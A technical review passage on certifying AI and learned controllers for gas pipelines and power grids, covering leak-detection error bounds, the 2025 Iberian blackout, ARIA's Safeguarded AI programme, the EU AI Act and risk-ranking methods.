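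The theorem also helps when a customer takes more gas than planned. Pressure can leave its certified range elsewhere only after it has done so at a customer whose withdrawals are outside their planned range, so the operator only has to watch the pressure at those customers. On a five-node test network, withdrawals at one node crossed their planned limit after 3.9 hours. The pressure there crossed its limit 1.8 hours later, and the pressure at a second node did so 0.8 hours after that. If the operator returns the withdrawal to its limit when the pressure at the first node reaches the edge of its range, the whole network stays within the certified pressures. This requires an accurate pressure reading at that node, so the operator should act early enough to allow for the meter's error.

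### Finding leaks by balancing the gas

Leak detection software usually compares inflow with outflow, so meter errors limit what it can find. Suppose two flow meters are each accurate to within 5 cubic metres an hour. The difference between their readings can be wrong by up to 10, so an alarm that sounds only above 10 is never false. But a leak of 15 may read as anything from 5 to 25, and only leaks above 20 are sure to trigger the alarm.

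Flow readings from the two ends of a pipeline cannot always show whether it is leaking. If each meter can be off by 5 and they read 995 in and 985 out, the true flows could both be 990, with no leak, or they could be 1,000 and 980, with a leak of 20. Any detector that uses only these two readings, including a neural network, must either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the leak in the second. To avoid both errors, it needs more information, such as pressures or a longer record.

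The balance also has to allow for changes in line pack, the gas stored in the pipe:

$$\text{leaked gas} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow} - \text{increase in line pack}$$

A 19 km pipe with an inner diameter of 20 cm has a volume of about 600 cubic metres. If the change in its average pressure is uncertain by 0.1 bar, the change in stored gas is uncertain by about 60 cubic metres. This error doesn't grow with time, but the amount of leaked gas does, so a balance taken over a longer period detects smaller leaks.

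| Length of the balance | Largest possible error | Smallest leak sure to trigger an alarm | Gas lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70 m³ | 140 m³ an hour | 140 m³ |
| 6 hours | 120 m³ | 40 m³ an hour | 240 m³ |
| 24 hours | 300 m³ | 25 m³ an hour | 600 m³ |

The balance cannot guarantee detection of a leak below 20 cubic metres an hour, however long it runs, because a steady meter bias affects the balance in the same way as a leak. An operator could measure the bias while the pipeline seems sound and subtract it, but this would also hide any leak that already exists.

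Large pipelines have the same problem on a bigger scale. With meters accurate to 0.5% of the flow, only leaks above 2% of the flow are certain to be found. On a pipeline carrying a million cubic metres an hour, that threshold is 20,000 cubic metres an hour.

These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. As with coordinated falsification on a grid, an attacker who controls both meters can hide a leak of any size.

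### From instrument error to detectable leak size

Operators usually accept some false alarms, because a system that never raised one would miss too many leaks. In *Hazardous Liquid Leak Detection Techniques and Processes*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Liou, Hall and McMahon (2003) explain that a lower threshold catches more leaks but raises more false alarms, and that even the best threshold leaves some of both errors. They conclude that software based on flow and pressure readings is unsuitable for detecting very small leaks. They also note that operators may temporarily raise the threshold when a pump starts or a valve moves, because the line pack is then more uncertain, but this makes a leak that begins at that time harder to detect.

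The main guidance is the American Petroleum Institute (API) technical report 1149, *Pipeline Variable Uncertainties and Their Effects on Leak Detectability* (2015), which gives procedures for predicting how measurement errors limit leak detection. PRCI's *A New Look at the Pipeline Variable Uncertainties* (2014), a set of slides from the industry project behind the revision, explains the procedure. A reference model calculates the pipeline's true state. The software then adds errors with the bias and scatter of the real instruments and runs the leak detection method on the resulting data. The method usually reports some apparent leak even though none exists. Repeating this many times with different random errors shows how large these apparent leaks get, and therefore how small a real leak the method can detect and how quickly.

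Suppose the apparent leaks in the repetitions follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 cubic metres an hour. An alarm threshold of 10 would then cause false alarms in about 0.6% of hours, or roughly once a week. It would catch a leak of 15 in the first hour 89% of the time, although the worst-case calculation doesn't guarantee detection of a leak that size. The probability is more useful for daily work, but it depends on the assumed errors and doesn't hold against an attacker.

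One vendor who commented on the draft warned that the method becomes unworkable on networks with hundreds of instruments, because each repetition can require simulating many hours of operation.

API's recommended practice 1130 covers leak detection software for liquid pipelines. According to *Leak Detection Mass Balance CPM and RTM per API 1130* (Green, 2026), it evaluates a system by its sensitivity, accuracy, reliability and robustness. Here, robustness means the system still gives useful results when conditions change or data are missing, which is a much looser requirement than a robustness certificate.

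The best evidence on individual errors comes from a University of Alberta simulation of a 150 km oil pipeline, *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Computer Model-Based Leak Detection System* (2017). It tested commercial software that compares the readings with a physical model. When the readings and the model disagree, the software adjusts the friction, the speed of pressure waves and the readings themselves, with a penalty for each adjustment, and attributes any remaining disagreement to a leak. Realistic errors barely affected the detection of leaks that were 30% of the flow, but they often completely hid leaks that were 2%.

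Timing errors had the worst effect. The control system reads its sensors one after another but gives all the readings the same time stamp, so some time stamps can be wrong by up to 10 seconds. Timing errors also make leaks harder to locate. A leak sends a pressure wave in both directions, and the difference between its arrival times at two sensors shows where the leak is. In liquids the wave travels at about 1 km a second, so an error of 10 seconds in that difference moves the estimated position by about 5 km.

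### Learned leak detectors and compressor control

It is unclear how far anyone has formally verified learned leak detectors or compressor controllers. The gas-network proofs above concern physical models and conventional optimisation, not neural networks. DNV, which sells assurance services, has recently worked on the British government-backed Intelligent Gas Grid programme. It reports that doubts about transparency and AI outputs still slow adoption in parts of the energy sector (World Oil, *DNV warns AI scaling in energy networks requires digital trust*, 2026).

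Good evidence is lacking partly because leaks are rare. The Alberta study counts 59 leaks on Canada's international and interprovincial oil pipelines between 2008 and 2016, or fewer than seven a year. Even if a detector had caught all 59, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 95% of similar leaks. Operators could create test leaks by draining fluid from a working pipeline, but they seldom do because it is expensive and complicated. They also keep most of their operating records private. Developers therefore train and test largely on simulated leaks, and a detector may learn features of the simulator that real pipelines lack.

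False alarms are also hard to control because leaks are rare. A detector that checks for leaks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly reports a leak in one of every 10,000 leak-free checks, it raises about 53 false alarms a year on a single pipeline. A test score of 99.99% may still be too low for a control room.

A certificate for a learned detector would prove both that no readings from a sound pipeline, within the meters' errors, trigger the alarm and that all readings from a pipeline with a leak above some size do. The main obstacle is probably describing every pattern that a sound pipeline can produce when pumps start, valves move and the fluid changes. Computing power is likely a smaller obstacle, because four instruments read once a minute for an hour give 240 inputs, fewer than the largest power-flow problems in VNN-COMP have.

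Learned compressor control can be certified more simply. If a neural network proposes the next day's compressor schedule, the operator can check it with the two extreme simulations of Misra and colleagues, however large the network is. This works only if the operator commits to the schedule in advance. A network that keeps adjusting the compressors in response to readings would act differently in each case, so the two simulations would not cover it. Testing such a controller is also slow, because its mistakes may take hours to show up in the pressure.

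### Gas-fired power stations

Errors in a pipeline reach the power grid mainly through gas-fired power stations. Vuffray and colleagues list these stations among the customers whose gas withdrawals are uncertain, partly because the stations make up for changes in renewable output.

Suppose station B in the three-bus grid burns gas from the outlet of the 60 bar pipe. At 50% efficiency, it needs about 30 thousand cubic metres an hour to produce 150 MW. Other customers take 70 thousand, so the total flow is 100 thousand and the outlet pressure is 51.0 bar. The redispatch that relieved line A–C doubled B's output to 300 MW, which raises the flow to 130 thousand and lowers the outlet pressure to 43.7 bar. With errors of 1% in inlet pressure and 5% in flow, the outlet pressure could be as low as 40.8 bar.

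If B's turbines need at least 42 bar, the redispatch looks safe from the readings but has no certificate. If B shuts down, the city loses 300 MW, and station A can replace only 150 MW of it. A check of the grid alone would not reveal the problem. The pressure falls slowly because the pipe first releases about 40,000 cubic metres of stored gas, enough to meet B's extra demand for more than an hour. This gives the operator time to react but also makes the dispatch look fine at first.

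The uncertainty set for the pipeline therefore has to include the grid's forecast errors. If wind output is 12 MW below forecast and a gas-fired station fills the gap, the station burns an extra 2,400 cubic metres of gas an hour. A regional drop in wind affects many stations at once, so it is quite realistic for all of them to take their maximum together. The stations may also increase their output within minutes, and monotonicity can fail when changes are this fast.

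N-1 security doesn't fully cover this risk either, because low pressure in one pipeline can shut down several power stations together.

Failures can also spread from the grid to the pipeline, because some compressors run on electricity. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, gas shortages shut down power stations while power cuts stopped gas equipment. A certificate that assumes an inlet pressure within 1% of 60 bar does not cover a power cut at the compressor that maintains that pressure.

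## Whether proofs should be required before AI is deployed

A regulator could forbid AI from making decisions on a grid or pipeline until someone has proved those decisions safe. The argument for such a rule is based on the weaknesses of testing, while the objections mostly concern the assumptions and resources a proof requires.

### Dalrymple's case for proof

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, expects AI to spot trouble on a grid within milliseconds and to let operators keep smaller safety margins. Dalrymple, who at the time directed a British research programme on provably safe AI, argues that tests alone cannot justify trusting AI with such decisions:

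1. Tests cover a tiny fraction of possible situations. They may include equipment failures in many kinds of weather, yet miss a transformer that overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output.
2. Repairs after a failed test are piecemeal. A rule that stops the AI from shutting down a power station at times of high demand could also block a necessary emergency shutdown.
3. Tests show how a system behaved in the conditions tried, but they give no numerical guarantee about other conditions.
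4. Developers of AI for critical systems should therefore write the safety requirements as equations and have the AI produce a proof that it meets them. A separate program should check the proof before anyone deploys the AI. Operators should then keep monitoring whether the real grid still matches the proof's assumptions.

Tests can give a numerical guarantee, as the random audit of skipped outages does, so the claim that they give none is too strong. Dalrymple recommends following the example of nuclear power, where standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to simulate about 30,000 independent years without a dangerous failure, or some 260 million hourly grid states. At the 0.22 seconds per state that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis measured on a 14-bus grid, a hundred processors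 could check them in about a week. A national grid would take far longer. The result would hold only if the simulated years resembled real ones and nobody was choosing inputs to cause a failure.

Proofs are better at covering combinations of conditions. If an engineer certifies a model for temperatures up to 45 °C and for any solar output, the uncertainty set includes a cloudy heatwave even if nobody thought of one. But someone still has to think of each kind of event. Dalrymple also gives the example of a cyberattack that disables several substations at once. Most grid certificates would not cover this because they assume a fixed layout.

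Proofs don't end piecemeal repairs either. When a proof fails, the engineer gets a counterexample at best, and then has to patch or retrain the model, much as after a failed test. But the engineer can then verify the patched model over the whole set again, which would expose the blocked emergency shutdown if the specification required emergency shutdowns to work.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

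Dalrymple's main example is the blackout of 28 April 2025. While the investigation was still under way, Dalrymple cited experts at Spain's grid operator who suspected that fluctuating renewable output had led to synchronisation problems. Dalrymple suggested that AI could help by timing battery use better and keeping renewable plants from disturbing the grid's frequency.

In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, 49 experts trace the collapse to high voltage instead. Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and their loss pushed it higher still. Spain lost about 2,000 MW of generation in three steps within 20 seconds. The frequency fell and the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe only after these losses.

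Changes in renewable output played a part. Many renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power, which holds the voltage down, in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) absorbs only 10 Mvar after its output halves, even if the voltage is already too high. Conventional generators also gave too little voltage support. Shunt reactors can absorb reactive power too, but operators had to switch them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, a minute before the collapse.

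All of these problems can be fixed without AI. ENTSO-E (2026) describes the panel's recommendations as relying on solutions that are "already technologically deployable". The blackout is therefore weak evidence that grids need AI, with or without proofs. It is more useful for identifying what would have had to be correct in a proof.

### Wrong models and missing requirements

Suppose an engineer had certified an AI controller to keep Spain's 400 kV grid below 435 kV, the highest voltage Spanish rules allowed. An engineer who based the model on those rules would have assumed that generators absorbed the required reactive power and disconnected only at the required voltages. In reality, some generators did not follow the reactive power rule, and many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Generators could therefore have disconnected earlier than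 the model predicted, even if the proof had no errors.

Dalrymple partly anticipates this objection, because under the proposal the guarantee holds only while the grid matches the model, and operators are supposed to monitor the match. Monitoring needs good instruments and enough time. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, investigators had too few phasor measurement units to fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded the blackout. The last two large losses of generation came one second apart, which is shorter than the usual interval between SCADA readings. Voltages had been varying noticeably since 10:30, so an earlier warning was possible. But monitoring voltages and flows cannot reveal that a generator's protection is set wrongly until the generator disconnects.

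A better reply is that engineers must write such assumptions down to construct a proof. An inspector can then check plant by plant that "every generator on this list stays connected below 440 kV." In an ordinary simulation, the same assumption may go unnoticed in the software.

Missing requirements are harder to deal with, because nobody can inspect a requirement that nobody has thought of. The Iberian blackout, for example, was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, and a certificate that covered only overloaded lines would not have addressed that risk.

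Separately certified systems can also interfere with each other. Energy Systems Catapult's *AI risks for energy networks*, a publicly funded British study, warns that algorithms in different parts of a network may have conflicting objectives and cause oscillations. For example, a controller that cancels the whole measured voltage deviation works on its own. But if two such controllers on the same line both correct a deviation of 0.5 kV, they turn it into −0.5 kV, then back into 0.5 kV, indefinitely. A proof that either controller works would be valid in a model that left out the other, but it would not rule out this oscillation.

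### What a guarantee costs

Proofs cost money to write, and the safety margins they require add to daily operating costs. Dalrymple points out that Britain's grid operator already spends over £3 billion a year on balancing, partly because it keeps large safety margins. If certification raised that bill by 1%, it would cost about £30 million a year. A certified AI may need more margin than an uncertified one but less than operators keep today without AI, so whether certification raises the bill depends on which of the two it is compared with. The certified stability dispatch on the South Carolina model cost only 0.12% more than the uncertified one, but that was a single case.

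AI is making proofs easier to write, at least for software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the programme Dalrymple used to direct, Ammann points to seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI tools to change that. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

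If AI could write proofs easily, that would largely answer the objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but it would do much less to answer the modelling objection. A programming language defines exactly what each instruction does, while the reactance of a power line comes from a database that may be wrong, whoever writes the proof. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools that help people audit them.

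Proofs that take less computation could also reduce some of the daily cost. Where a certified bound is much worse than the true worst case, as for the voltages of the 793-bus OPF proxy, a tighter bound might justify a smaller margin, though meter errors would still require some margin.

For AI that controls a power grid continuously, a direct proof that the neural network keeps the grid stable may not be tractable, according to Ammann. Ammann considers learned Lyapunov functions a promising alternative, though so far these cover only small systems.

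### Whether ordinary protection is enough

Power grids have automatic protection that acts regardless of what an AI recommends. Relays disconnect overloaded equipment, and load shedding cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. If these defences always worked, a mistake by an AI deployed without a proof could be expensive but not catastrophic.

The Iberian blackout shows that a grid's emergency defences don't always work. Load shedding started in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Generator protection drove the cascade by disconnecting plants. The same defences would have been inadequate if an AI had let voltages drift too high.

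Many uses of AI have little need for proof, though. Dalrymple also discusses the substation fire that closed Heathrow airport in March 2025, and suggests that AI could monitor transformers for signs of ageing. A false alarm would lead to an unneeded inspection, and a missed warning would leave the utility no worse off than before, as long as it keeps up its normal inspections. The case for requiring a proof is strongest where AI acts by itself, too fast for people to correct it, and where existing protection may not contain the damage.

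Even there, supervision sometimes persuades operators without a proof, as with Swissgrid's automatic balancing tool.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test Dalrymple's proposal in practice with a £59 million programme. In its planned "gatekeeper" workflow, advanced AI would build a narrow product for a particular setting, and the product could be used only with a checked proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* includes energy networks among the applications it invited proposals for.

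One of the resulting projects was SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford. Over the next decade, Britain will connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid, too many for one central program to dispatch. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned controllers coordinate, could manage them. According to the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, system operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. If so, proofs could speed up the use of AI rather than delay it.

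The team planned a set of increasingly difficult test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and a version of that platform for the gatekeeper workflow. The project's own page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two main outputs so far: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by quickly limiting their power use. The page does not mention a safety proof for either.

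In late 2025, ARIA turned away from an £18 million machine-learning effort to develop the gatekeeper and moved the money to general tools for writing and checking proofs. It later shifted the programme's applications to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. First-round projects, including SAGEflex, continue to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects on proofs for security-critical software and hardware.

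ARIA attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected, which disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It does not cite any failure of the energy projects. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme has therefore neither confirmed nor refuted Dalrymple's claim for power grids. Energy remains on its list of possible later applications, and Ammann leaves open another call for proposals in 2027, but the programme ends that year.

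### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity and gas, to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, and may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The article doesn't require a formal proof.

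These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) summarises the changes. The law firm DLA Piper and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

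Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the robustness duties. It accepts statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a combination. In one example, a provider cannot find a suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical methods instead. AESIA notes that formal methods tend to need more computing power and memory, but it still recommends verifying global as well as local robustness, which testing alone cannot do. It also uses "certification" loosely, listing ethical licences and seals among the ways to establish guarantees of robustness, so a "certified" system may have no mathematical proof behind it.

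Technical standards will probably settle what counts as appropriate, because a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. AESIA expected the main standard on robustness to be prEN 18229-2. A draft with that number covered accuracy and robustness, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records that comments on it closed on 6 January 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows that the number now belongs to a draft on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists robustness as Part 5 of the series. Work on that part began on 4 August 2026, only 16 months before the duties apply.

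A separate draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as providing objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate.

Companies that want to use proofs can already follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (*Artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). It explains how to apply formal methods to neural networks and presents them as a complement to statistical testing.

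### British and American guidance

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, shares Dalrymple's premise but draws a different conclusion. Its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and sets out good practice on governance, risk management and staff competence, in proportion to the risk. The guidance is voluntary, but companies must still comply with their licence conditions and other laws.

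Ofgem may become more specific. In Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), workshop participants stressed that the benefits of AI arrive only once companies show that they meet expectations for safety and security. Ofgem's *AI assurance call for input* (2026) then invited evidence on the effectiveness and shortcomings of tools for testing, monitoring, explaining and auditing AI. Researchers could use the consultation to argue for formal proofs.

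In the United States, no federal rule appears to require a formal proof for AI on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces reliability and cybersecurity standards that apply to grid operators whatever software they use. The Department of Energy publishes guidance and funds research, but does not license grid software.

One of the department's awards would give Qinghua Li's team at the University of Arkansas $750,000 for software that finds weaknesses in whole chains of AI models and defends them against attacks, according to the university's *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026). The award was not yet official when the university announced it in August 2026.

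When one model's output feeds into another, certifying each model separately does not necessarily certify the whole chain. Suppose an attacker can shift a load forecast by at most 10 MW, and a security classifier that uses the forecast is certified for errors of up to 5 MW. Even if both bounds are correct, the classifier's answer is not guaranteed when an attack shifts the forecast by more than 5 MW. Searching for weaknesses may find such gaps, but it cannot prove that none remain.

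### Ranking AI systems by risk

Regulators could require proofs only for the riskiest uses. Heymann, Huang and colleagues, in *AI systems in the energy sector*, propose a way to rank them with seven yes-or-no questions:

- Do people, rather than instruments, supply the input data?
- Do the data arrive in real time?
- Are the data private?
- Is the model a black box?
- Does the model keep updating itself?
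- Does its output feed an automated process?
- Could a failure cause harm beyond one person or place?

On each question, a system with a "no" gains points equal to the share of the other systems with a "yes", and a system with a "yes" loses points equal to the share with a "no". The final score is the average over all seven questions, and a higher score means less risk. Heymann and colleagues applied the method to six real or proposed systems for electricity transmission and energy policy.

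| AI system | "Yes" answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns in simulated power shortages | 1 | 0.46 |
| Forecasting demand | 2 | 0.29 |
| Handling requests to connect renewable plants | 3 | 0.11 |
| Assessing grid security close to real time | 5 | −0.23 |
| Estimating energy savings from smart meters | 5 | −0.23 |
| Controlling the grid's layout automatically | 6 | −0.40 |

The paper gives the demand forecaster's score as −0.29, but the score's seven parts average +0.29. With equal weights, the scoring ranks the systems in the same order as a simple count of "yes" answers. It also ranks the security tool equal to the smart-meter model, although only the security tool could contribute to a blackout.

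Weighting the questions can correct this. Heymann and colleagues asked six experts how much each question should count, and five gave the most weight to wider harm. When the researchers varied the weights at random, only two of the six systems could change rank, by one place and with a probability below 20%.

None of the questions is about robustness, so certifying a controller does not change its score. A regulator could use the score to decide which systems need a certificate, but would have to examine the uncertainty set, the specification and the physical model to decide whether a particular certificate is good enough.
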